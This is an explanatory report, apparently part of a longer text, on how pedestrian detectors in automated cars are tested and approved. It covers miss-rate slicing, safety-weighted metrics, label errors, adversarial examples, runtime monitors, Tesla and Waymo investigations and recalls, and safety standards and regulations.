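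An average can easily hide a gap of that size. If a detector misses 5% of adults and 25% of children, and children make up a tenth of the test set, its overall miss rate is 7%, which would meet SMIRK's limit.

Part of the explanation may be that children are small. A child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 30 metres appears about as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at 48 metres. *Bias Behind the Wheel* therefore also compares the sizes of the boxes around children and adults, and around detected and undetected pedestrians. If the detection gap vanished for boxes of equal size, developers would know they needed better detection of small objects. But the gap would be just as dangerous, because the car has to brake for the child at 30 metres whatever the reason for the miss.

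*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares eight detectors, five of them built specifically for pedestrians, on the ECP-DP dataset. It finds that performance differs between body poses, which most safety requirements don't mention. It also cites earlier evidence that detectors miss people with darker skin more often. These studies used research detectors, so they don't measure the gap in any production car, but they do show that a carmaker shouldn't assume there is none.

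The remedy is slice testing, in which testers set a limit for each group and report each result separately. But the number of groups grows quickly. Three age groups, four kinds of weather, four light levels, four distances and three degrees of occlusion give 576 combinations. A 7% limit requires at least 42 pedestrians per combination, so the test needs more than 24,000 in total. If a detector missed exactly 7% of pedestrians in every combination, about 27 of the 576 combinations would still pass by luck.

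Testers can reduce the work by covering every pair of conditions, as SMIRK's developers did in their simulated drives. Here, as few as 16 combinations might cover every pair. But these tests could miss a fault that appears only for children in rain at dusk, because it requires all three conditions at once.

### Misses at 10 metres and at 80 metres

A miss rate counts a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and one 80 metres ahead equally, although the consequences are very different. Suppose someone steps in front of a car travelling at 70 km/h, and the detector misses the person for half a second. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the speed at impact is

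$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{\max\left(0,\; v^2 - 2a\,(d - v\tau)\right)}$$

where *v* is the initial speed, *a* the deceleration, *d* the distance at which the person appears, and τ the delay.

| Distance | Impact speed with immediate detection | Impact speed after half a second of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | no impact | no impact |
| 30 m | no impact | 35 km/h |
| 10 m | 56 km/h | 70 km/h |

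At 80 metres, the misses do no harm. At 30 metres, they turn a safe stop into a collision. At 10 metres, the car hits the person either way, but the misses make the impact worse. Giving closer pedestrians more weight would therefore be too crude, because the misses that matter most can be near the edge of the stopping distance, which depends on speed, tyres and rain.

A safety-weighted metric is meant to account for this. It can multiply each miss by an estimate of its consequences, such as the added impact speed. Alternatively, the car's planning software can be run twice, once with the detector's output and once with the true objects, and the detector scored by how much the planned path changes. Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed a metric of this second kind in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). When it ranked the severity of errors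 differently from standard metrics, people agreed with the new metric's ranking 79% of the time.

A metric can agree with people's judgement without predicting crashes. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tim Schreier and colleagues tested the link to driving more directly. They put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator and checked which metrics best predicted how well the car drove. A score that combines average precision with errors in position, size and speed was a better predictor than average precision alone. Their results for planner-based metrics led them to warn against relying on those metrics alone.

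The case for a safety-weighted metric is strong in principle, but we can't assume that a particular one works. Planner-based metrics also inherit the planner's mistakes. If the planner ignores cyclists, failing to detect a cyclist doesn't change the plan, so it doesn't lower the detector's score.

### Missing and wrong labels

Every miss rate is calculated from labels marking the people in each image, and annotators sometimes leave people out. In 2020, Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow reported a manual check of 15,000 images from a popular driving dataset released by Udacity. He found problems in 4,986 of them, or 33%. The labels left out thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists.

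An unlabelled pedestrian can't count as a miss. If annotators overlook 3% of pedestrians, and the detector misses 2% of the labelled ones and half of the unlabelled ones, its true miss rate is

$$0.97 \times 2\% + 0.03 \times 50\% \approx 3.4\%$$

although the test gives 2%. It is realistic to assume a higher miss rate for the unlabelled people, since whatever hides a person from an annotator can also hide them from a network. The problem is probably worse when annotators only approve boxes that another program suggested.

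Annotators can also mislabel other objects as pedestrians. If an annotator labels a statue as a pedestrian, a detector that correctly ignores it is scored as having missed a pedestrian. Testers can fix these errors easily, because they only have to check the recorded misses. Missing labels are harder to find, since nobody knows which images to check.

Two annotators working separately can help. If one finds 950 pedestrians, the other finds 940, and 900 appear on both lists, they have found 990 different people. If the two make their mistakes independently, the estimated total is

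$$\frac{950 \times 940}{900} \approx 992$$

so about two people are missing from both lists. But someone in dark clothes in a dark doorway is hard for both annotators to see, so the true number is probably higher. A lidar on the test vehicle would be a better check because darkness doesn't affect it.

Simulators avoid labelling errors, but their images are artificial. Houben and colleagues say that a core challenge is getting networks trained on synthetic images to work on real ones.

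### Changes chosen by an attacker

Someone who wants a detector to fail can look for an image it gets wrong. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, often invisible to people, that causes a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) reviews a decade of research on such attacks on traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane marking and lidar.

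The basic attack calculates how to shift each pixel so that the error rises, much as training calculates how to shift each weight so that the error falls. Ordinary camera noise is much less harmful, even if it changes each pixel by the same amount. In a weighted sum of *n* pixel values with weights of equal size, an attacker can make every change push the result in the same direction, so the total effect grows with *n*. Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with √*n*. A colour image of SMIRK's size has about 1.08 million values, so the deliberate change has roughly 1,000 times the effect. A real network is not one weighted sum, but this helps explain how a detector can pass every test with random noise and still fail under attack.

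An attacker who has the network's weights can directly calculate image changes that cause errors. Without the weights, an attacker can send the network many images and study its outputs, or develop an attack on another network that may also work on this one. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. An attacker may also alter physical objects, for example by modifying a traffic sign so that cars misread it.

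A measured miss rate can't rule out these attacks, because it estimates how often failures happen in ordinary traffic, and an attacker deliberately makes a rare input common. Yan and Yin consider training on altered images and randomized smoothing the two most promising defences. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which allows a guarantee, with high probability, that small changes to the image won't change the answer. An accident forecast shouldn't count such attacks without evidence that people carry them out, but a safety case still has to cover who might try them and what would stop them.

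Testers can search for failures in ordinary conditions much as an attacker would. They give each simulated drive a margin, such as the detector's lowest confidence for a nearby pedestrian minus the required 0.8. A program then varies the rain, sun angle and pedestrian's path, keeps the drives with the smallest margins, and varies those further until a margin becomes negative. Yang and Wang propose a similar loop that adds sensor faults and stays within the ODD. Such a search can find failures between the conditions on a fixed list, like those that Ghalan and colleagues calculated at intermediate strengths of fog. However, the number of failures found depends on how thoroughly the program searches, so it is not an estimate of how often failures occur.

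### Equal scores, different networks

Two networks can get the same score on a test set and fail on different inputs outside it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers' accuracy was nearly identical on the standard test images but varied many times more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones.

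Networks with similar scores can rely on different features because the training images don't fully determine which features a network learns, and its starting weights influence the result. One pedestrian detector might rely partly on the stripes of zebra crossings and another only on the person's shape. As long as the test images contain the stripes, the miss rate can't distinguish the two detectors, so choosing between them by score is more or less random.

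Comparing two detectors can reveal errors without labelled data. When they disagree about whether a person is present somewhere, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of encounters in fog, at least one must have an error rate of 10% or more in those conditions. Testers could run this check on huge amounts of unlabelled video and send only the disagreements to annotators. The check can't find mistakes that both detectors make, and networks trained on the same images are likely to share many of them.

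### Monitors for unfamiliar input

Testing before release can't cover everything, so engineers also add runtime monitors, programs that check the network while the car is driving. Some look for images unlike the training data. Houben and colleagues explain that networks often produce high confidence scores for such images, so these scores are not a reliable warning. A common alternative is an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly, so a monitor such as SMIRK's image check raises an alarm when the error is large.

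By contrast, the monitor that Yang and Wang tested compares the detector's output with a written rule. It is ordinary code, generated automatically from their requirement about confidence within 30 metres, so an engineer can verify it much as SMIRK's developers could verify the radar program. It used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
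|---|---|---|
| SMIRK's image check | 307 of 330 false positives (93%) | 2,762 of 151,976 correct detections (1.8%) |
| Yang and Wang's rule | 29 of 31 failed drives (93.5%) | 0 in 100 ordinary drives |

The two rows measure different things. SMIRK's check catches false positives, so a false alarm can make the car ignore a real person. The second monitor is meant to catch unreliable pedestrian detection, so a false alarm might make the car brake or slow down needlessly.

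In one of the drives where the second monitor worked, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor flagged that someone nearby had disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area. In another drive, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. That broke the rule, but the detector never completely lost the person, so it's debatable whether the car was in danger.

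The 93.5% result mostly shows that the monitor checks its rule correctly, because Yang and Wang defined a failed drive by the same requirement that the monitor enforces. The monitor missed two failures. In both, the detector classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The monitor's rule applies only to objects that the detector classifies as pedestrians, so it did not cover these cases.

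Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has the correct answer, but a car on the road can't, because it relies on the detector to identify pedestrians. A second sensor could supply some of the missing information, but then the protection would come from the sensor, not the rule.

Monitors therefore need their own validation. With only 31 failures, the 95% interval for the share caught is about 79% to 99%. For false alarms, Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6% of drives, which could still be far too many. Suppose the detector fails dangerously in one drive in 1,000, and the monitor catches 93.5% of those failures but raises a false alarm in 3.6% of the other drives. Only about one alarm in 40 would be genuine. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, nearly half of the alarms would be genuine.

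### Tesla's visibility warnings

A monitor also has to warn someone in time to act. Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar for this task in mid-2021, it added software to detect when glare, dust or something similar had degraded the cameras' view. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating whether this software gives its warnings early enough.

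NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not recognize common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to investigators also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings indicate two perception failures, one in the detector and one in the software that should have noticed the poor visibility.

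Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA has since asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, about its design strategies and testing.

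These findings are preliminary, and nine crashes can't give a failure rate without a count of the drives in poor visibility. The crash count may also be too low. NHTSA believes that limits in how Tesla labelled its internal data could have led to under-reporting, so missing labels can affect crash records as well as test images.

The case also illustrates the argument for independent redundancy. Glare that blinds a camera is likely to disrupt both the detector and any monitor using the same images. Radar is largely unaffected by glare, so a system like BMW's, with a camera, a radar and a lidar, has a better chance of detecting the vehicle ahead than a camera-only system. NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented these crashes, and radar can also have trouble detecting stationary objects.

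### Waymo and stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles and explained the behavior in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in.

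By this account, Waymo's software includes a function that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. A test of school-bus detection could still have given a perfect score, because these cars had already reacted to the bus.

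The recall also shows why an update can invalidate old measurements. The function for priority vehicles already existed, and the harmful behaviour appeared only when Waymo changed a different part of the software. Engineers who retested only the changed part might have found that its predictions were better on average.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Release of the software |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment |
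| 22 September | First known incident |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo decides on a recall |

Waymo found the first incident through its own field monitoring, and the fix reached the first cars about six weeks later. This is an advantage of a fleet that one company owns and can update remotely, but a mistake can also reach thousands of cars in a few weeks. No collision resulted, so Waymo's crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. A count of one specific kind of event revealed it, along with reports from schools and 12 police citations that Waymo linked to the fault.

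The incidents continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside stopped for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The assistant answered no, and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The board calls these findings preliminary and has not yet determined the cause.

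This failure differs from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly but asked its human backup to confirm something a camera should be able to see, and the human got it wrong. A human assistant is therefore another component whose error rate someone has to measure. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, so people make this mistake too, though that doesn't excuse the car's failure.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

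### Other recalls

Waymo's later recalls also concern what the car did after detecting something. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which, on faster roads, the car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it couldn't safely cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and followed an incident on 20 April in which an empty car encountered a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps. This narrowed the ODD, which is often the quickest way to deal with a condition that testing missed.

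In June, Waymo issued another recall, over driving near construction zones. It had already restricted motorway driving while it looked for the causes. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to motorways from 25 June. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that by November, California had barred Waymo's cars from the state's motorways because several had entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped motorway driving across the country and issued a recall over closed lanes, but had not yet finished a remedy. The November incidents may have had a different cause from those before June, but whatever testing preceded the return to motorways was not enough to show that the cars would stay out of closed lanes.

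A second recall in November followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view. A detector can't detect someone who is hidden from its sensors, so this would not count as an error in a miss rate based on visible people. The car needed to keep track of the officer's presence and allow for instructions it might have missed.

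## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

Standards and regulators influence how much evidence a carmaker has to collect before its cars are on the road. Recalls come later and deal with faults that testing missed. None of the main standards or regulators requires a proof of how a detector behaves on images it hasn't been tested on. They combine records of how developers built the network, measurements of the network or the whole car, and reports of what goes wrong in service, but in very different proportions.

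### Dividing one car between three standards

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it. ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole, along with any ordinary code inside the AI system that prepares the model's input or processes its output. In SMIRK, the pedestrian detector and the neural network used for the image check would come under ISO/PAS 8800, while the radar program and the hand-written plausibility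 rules would stay under ISO 26262. Because SMIRK relies on a camera, its developers would also need to apply ISO 21448 to hazards such as glare.

The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 follows the V-model, with extra steps for data and for the period after release:

1. Developers start a safety argument for the AI system and derive AI safety requirements from those of the vehicle.
2. They derive requirements for the dataset from the AI safety requirements.
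3. They collect the data and train the model.
4. They test the AI system alone, then check that it is safe once it is part of the vehicle.
5. They monitor it in service, and approve any modified version again before release.

Each AI safety requirement needs a two-way link to the data requirements that support it. An assessor who traced SMIRK's requirement on pedestrians' appearance to the training images would find no road workers in them. If the AI system can't meet a requirement, the developers have to return to an earlier stage of the V-model, where they can restrict the operating conditions, add another type of sensor or change the design.

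Skoglund and colleagues list test methods for the AI system itself, and these need very different amounts of access.

| Method | What a tester needs |
|---|---|
| Measuring precision and recall with a confidence interval | A network that the tester can run, and labelled test data |
| Adding noise or other disturbances to the input | The same |
| Searching for failures by following the network's gradients | The weights |
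| Choosing test cases after reviewing the model and its dataset | The model and the training data |
| Training repeatedly on different parts of the data | The training data and the training program |

They also write that nobody can use formal methods to determine whether such a model meets its safety requirements. That's a fair description of a full-size pedestrian detector, but it's too strong in general, given the proofs for small detectors in VNN-COMP.

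Skoglund and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, to a battery that overheats uncontrollably. The design puts the network in a "safety cage", a simple monitor without AI that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high integrity level under ISO 26262 and place less strict requirements on the network. However, Skoglund and colleagues warn that the network must still meet some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every kind of failure.

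This works better for batteries than for pedestrians. A thermometer can detect overheating directly, whatever the network has estimated. To notice that its detector has missed a pedestrian, a car needs another way of detecting people, which will probably involve another network.

### Target values

The Safety Integrity Framework, a paper by BMW engineers, criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for starting from performance targets that nobody has derived. ISO's August 2024 draft had a section on metrics, measurements and threshold design, but it was at most two pages long. The published scope leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, and a developer looking for an acceptable miss rate has to find it elsewhere.

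*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, gives the example of a hands-off driving function that the car should offer only on motorways. A perception module decides whether the car is on one. Under ISO 26262 the function gets no integrity level, because the driver is responsible for using it in the right place. But the analysis under ISO 21448 finds a hazard, because the module could mistake a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, and the driver could accept the offer and let go of the wheel.

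The Qualcomm engineers then require the module to be right at least 99% of the time in normal conditions, to be wrong no more than once in ten hours, and to update its confidence at least five times a second. At that rate, ten hours contain 180,000 updates. If each counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors in that time, while the second requirement permits only one.

The paper's example target for the vehicle is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one error per thousand kilometres, so the module would meet the target only if at most one error in a thousand led to an undesired event. The paper doesn't estimate that share. It presents the numbers as a proof of concept, and proposes measuring the remaining risk and tightening the requirements if that risk is too high. This procedure is sensible, but it requires a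 target to be set first.

No single number could be right for every car. Even for SMIRK, a miss rate of 7% could be far too strict or far too lax, depending on how the misses cluster. ISO 21448 instead accepts several principles for choosing a target, including that the new system must be at least as safe overall as what it replaces, that its benefits must outweigh any new risks, and that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

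These criteria can lead to different targets. Suppose human drivers cause 0.15 severe injuries per million hours, and a cheap extra sensor would cut an automated car's rate from 0.15 to 0.05. Without the sensor, the car is as safe as the human drivers it replaces, but its risk isn't as low as reasonably practicable. Two developers could both follow ISO 21448 and set limits that differ by a factor of three.

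### Safety cases and process audits

A safety case has to present all this material as an argument, and Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, distinguish two kinds. A product argument is based on features of the finished system, such as a measured miss rate. A process argument is based on how people developed and assessed the system, and its evidence could include a record showing that two annotators checked every label.

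An auditor can read every labelling rule and training log without learning what the network's weights do. This process evidence mainly gives reasons to trust or distrust the measurements. Loba and colleagues want a separate confidence argument to explain why anyone should believe the evidence. For a detector, that argument would have to cover overlap between training and test images.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It provides criteria for judging a case but, as Loba and colleagues point out, no process for constructing one. In a later paper, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2026), Loba, Graubohm and colleagues criticize a habit they think is widespread in the car industry, that of assembling the safety case just before release from whatever documents exist. The argument then tends to fit the evidence already collected. For example,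 a team with millions of daytime images for a detector might write a case that hardly mentions night driving. If the team had drafted the argument first, it would have seen the gap while there was still time to record at night.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is an overall safety framework for self-driving cars at Levels 3 and 4. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, explain that it extends ISO 26262 to cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback, and treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation. They doubt that following standards is enough for end-to-end networks, because no validated standards exist for them yet. One of them works at Wayve, a company that builds such networks.

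Their alternative is a safety case that includes "defeaters", explicit objections that the developers must either answer or accept as remaining risk. A useful defeater would be "The detector may be relying on zebra stripes." To answer it, developers would have to test the detector on roads without stripes, which they might never think to do if they only measured a general miss rate.

Automotive SPICE rates a supplier's development processes rather than the safety of its product, and carmakers use it to compare suppliers. Version 4.0, released in 2023, added four machine-learning processes, which cover requirements, architecture, training and model testing, and a supporting process for managing the data. A supplier could get a high rating even if its detector performs badly, as long as it planned and documented the project carefully, tested the detector properly and recorded the results.

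| | What the developer must show | Who usually checks | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument that connects requirements, data, tests and monitoring | An assessor inside or outside the company | Data records, and the weights for some tests |
| ISO/TS 5083 | That the whole automated driving system is acceptably safe | The same | Depends on the evidence used for the AI |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that meets the standard's criteria | An independent assessor | Depends on the claims in the case |
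| Automotive SPICE 4.0 | Well-managed development | An assessor, often for the carmaker | Project and data records, but not the weights |

All four are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding. None of them gives a regulator a right to the supplier's training images.

### Automatic emergency braking in the United States

Some rules set no requirements for the development process. One is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), a US rule of May 2024 that requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. The car only has to pass the tests, whether or not the system contains a neural network. The manufacturer itself certifies that the car passes, and NHTSA can buy one and check.

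According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also engage automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, but the car need not avoid the collision at those speeds. In the pedestrian tests, a dummy crosses the road, stands in the lane or walks along it, and a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. The car fails if it makes any contact. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) contains a revision that corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test and left most of the rule unchanged.

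FMVSS 127 includes just two tests for ghost braking. The car must drive over a steel plate and, in a separate test, between two parked cars without braking noticeably. False alarms on real roads have many more causes. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking "has not progressed" as expected* reports truck drivers' complaints that overpass shadows or guardrails on bends set off the brakes. The rule doesn't apply to heavy trucks, but the cameras and radars in cars are exposed to the same shadows and guardrails.

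Carmakers object mainly to the speeds in the rule. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report on Boursorama, describes a lawsuit by their trade group. The group calls the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology and predicts that cars built to comply would brake erratically.

There is a physical reason to take the second complaint seriously. A car that brakes at *a* metres per second squared must start when the time to collision with a stationary obstacle is still

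$$t_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v}{2a}$$

At 50 mph (22.4 metres per second), a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared has to start braking 1.6 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. A driver can also steer around the obstacle, and moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. So at 50 mph the system has to brake about 0.7 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve, and some drivers will have been about to swerve. At 25 mph, braking needs only 0.8 seconds, so the system can wait until it is too late to swerve. The 62 mph requirement conflicts with swerving less than it seems to, because in the fastest tests the driver is already braking, but not hard enough.

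In November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending large manufacturers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* identifies the action as a notice of proposed rulemaking, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as done. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

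NHTSA bases the proposal partly on its own preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which automatic emergency braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety groups oppose the delay. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) reports that one group finds it confounding that the government is also speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which depend on automatic braking too.

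### What a track test can reveal

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, also tests emergency braking without examining how the system works. Its ratings are not a legal requirement, but few carmakers want a low one. Since 2026 it has scored cars on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The crash avoidance tests include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Unlike FMVSS 127, Euro NCAP can give partial credit to a car that hits the dummy at a reduced speed, which reflects the harm better than a pass or fail.

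A track test covers the sensor, the network, the braking software, the brakes and the tyres together, and testers don't need the network's weights, its training images or the supplier's cooperation. If the car hits the dummy, that is a real failure, however good the development process was. NHTSA's results for 2025 models are useful for this reason.

A pass is much weaker evidence. Suppose a car completes 100 pedestrian tests without contact, 50 with an adult dummy and 50 with a child dummy. If these were independent encounters, they would support a failure rate below 3% at 95% confidence. But they involve only two "people". With a correlation of 0.5 between tests of the same dummy, the effective sample size is

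$$\frac{100}{1 + 49 \times 0.5} \approx 3.9$$

and the result supports only a failure rate below about 53%. The true correlation is unknown, but the example shows why repeating a test with the same dummy says little about other pedestrians.

The dummies and the test scenarios are also public. A supplier can legally photograph the dummy on a test track and add the pictures to its training set, perhaps with good intentions. The test would then have the same problem as a dataset with neighbouring frames in both the training and test halves, and a tester who can't see the training data couldn't detect it. Changing the dummy's clothes, the background or the light without notice would greatly reduce this problem. Euro NCAP has moved in this direction by including variations beyond the standard conditions in its 2026 protocols.

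### Approving cars that drive themselves

Tests with two dummies are clearly not enough for a car without an attentive driver, so the rules for automated driving also require documents and audits. The oldest international example is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways. It contains a limit that engineers can test directly. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than

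$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the difference in speed. The fraction is the time needed when braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds are for reacting. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. At ten images a second, a perception component would have about three images in which to recognize the manoeuvre, and less in practice because the brakes also need time to respond.

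Step 5 of the argument needs a requirement that follows from the physics of a collision, as this one does. But this requirement applies to the car's behaviour, not to its detector, and it sets no permitted share of failures. The authority can check it only in a sample of cases. For the rest, it examines the manufacturer's safety concept and audits its processes.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles follows the same pattern on a larger scale. A manufacturer must submit a safety concept to the approval authority, pass an audit of its safety management, and pass tests on a track and on public roads. It may use simulation if it can show the simulation is credible. After release, it must report on safety. Loba and colleagues note that international regulation now requires a safety argument for type approval. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader UN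 regulation on automated driving systems, which combines the same elements as the EU regulation.

Under these rules, the manufacturer gives the authority a description of the system but may keep confidential design material on its own premises, where the authority can inspect it. Similar confidential audits would help with closed training data. How closely inspectors examine the data depends on their time and expertise, since the rules don't require them to retrain a network or analyse its weights.

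The EU regulation also gives a rough guide of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that would take 30 million hours without a death. At 30 miles per hour, that is 900 million miles, more than three times what Waymo's whole fleet has driven without a human driver. Road tests therefore can't establish the figure before approval, so the authority has to rely on the safety concept, the simulation and the audit, and use reports from the road as a later check.

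The EU's AI Act places vehicles in a group of products with their own safety laws, and most of its duties for high-risk AI don't apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties, which include requirements for data quality, accuracy and robustness, into account when it writes new vehicle rules. For now, an assessor can't demand to see a supplier's training images on the basis of the AI Act alone.

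Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government plans to have the full regulatory system working in the second half of 2027. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's published comparisons use average drivers, so they would not show whether its cars meet the British standard without an estimate of how much safer careful and competent drivers are.

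In December 2025, China's industry ministry gave the country's first permits for Level 3 cars to two models. The Changan model is limited to traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox model is limited to certain roads in Beijing. Restricting the roads makes it easier to collect representative test data, because the testers know where the cars will drive.

The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet existing standards, and operators report crashes. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated cars (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). On the same day, it proposed adapting the brake standard to cars without pedals. The test would measure stopping distance from the moment the driving system sends its braking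 command. This is reasonable for testing brakes, but a car that detected a pedestrian two seconds too late would get the same result as one that detected the pedestrian immediately.

NHTSA has considerable power after a car is released, as the recalls of Waymo's cars show. It can also demand information about a system's design, as it has done with Tesla. The American approach thus relies mainly on evidence from cars already on the road, while European regulators ask for much more evidence before the first car is sold, but neither approach depends on understanding the network.

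### A driving test for networks

Human drivers are licensed even though their internal workings can't be inspected. In *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* (2020), Utesch, Brandies and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center take the human driving test as a model for approving automated cars. They propose four methods, all based on observed behaviour.

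The most original proposal borrows from experimental psychology. Psychologists learned a lot about human memory without seeing into the brain. They found, for instance, that people remember a row of digits much better when the digits are grouped, and they built such findings into a model that predicts what people will forget. Utesch and colleagues would show an automated car road signs, lane markings and other road users, hide them to different degrees, and record how the car reacts. They aim to model the car's abilities and predict its behaviour in untested situations.

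Another method is penetration testing, in which testers try to make the car fail, for example with tape, mud or a flashlight. Once the car has done well enough in both kinds of test, the driving system takes the equivalent of a theory exam: it runs in an ordinary car without controlling it, and engineers compare its decisions with the driver's. For the practical exam, it drives in real traffic with a human ready to take over.

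The theory exam could be very useful for testing a detector, because whenever the driver brakes for someone the detector missed, the engineers learn of the error without labeling any images. But drivers don't brake for most pedestrians, so the method would overlook many misses. Utesch and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can know whether the system's decision would have prevented an accident, because the car never carried it out.

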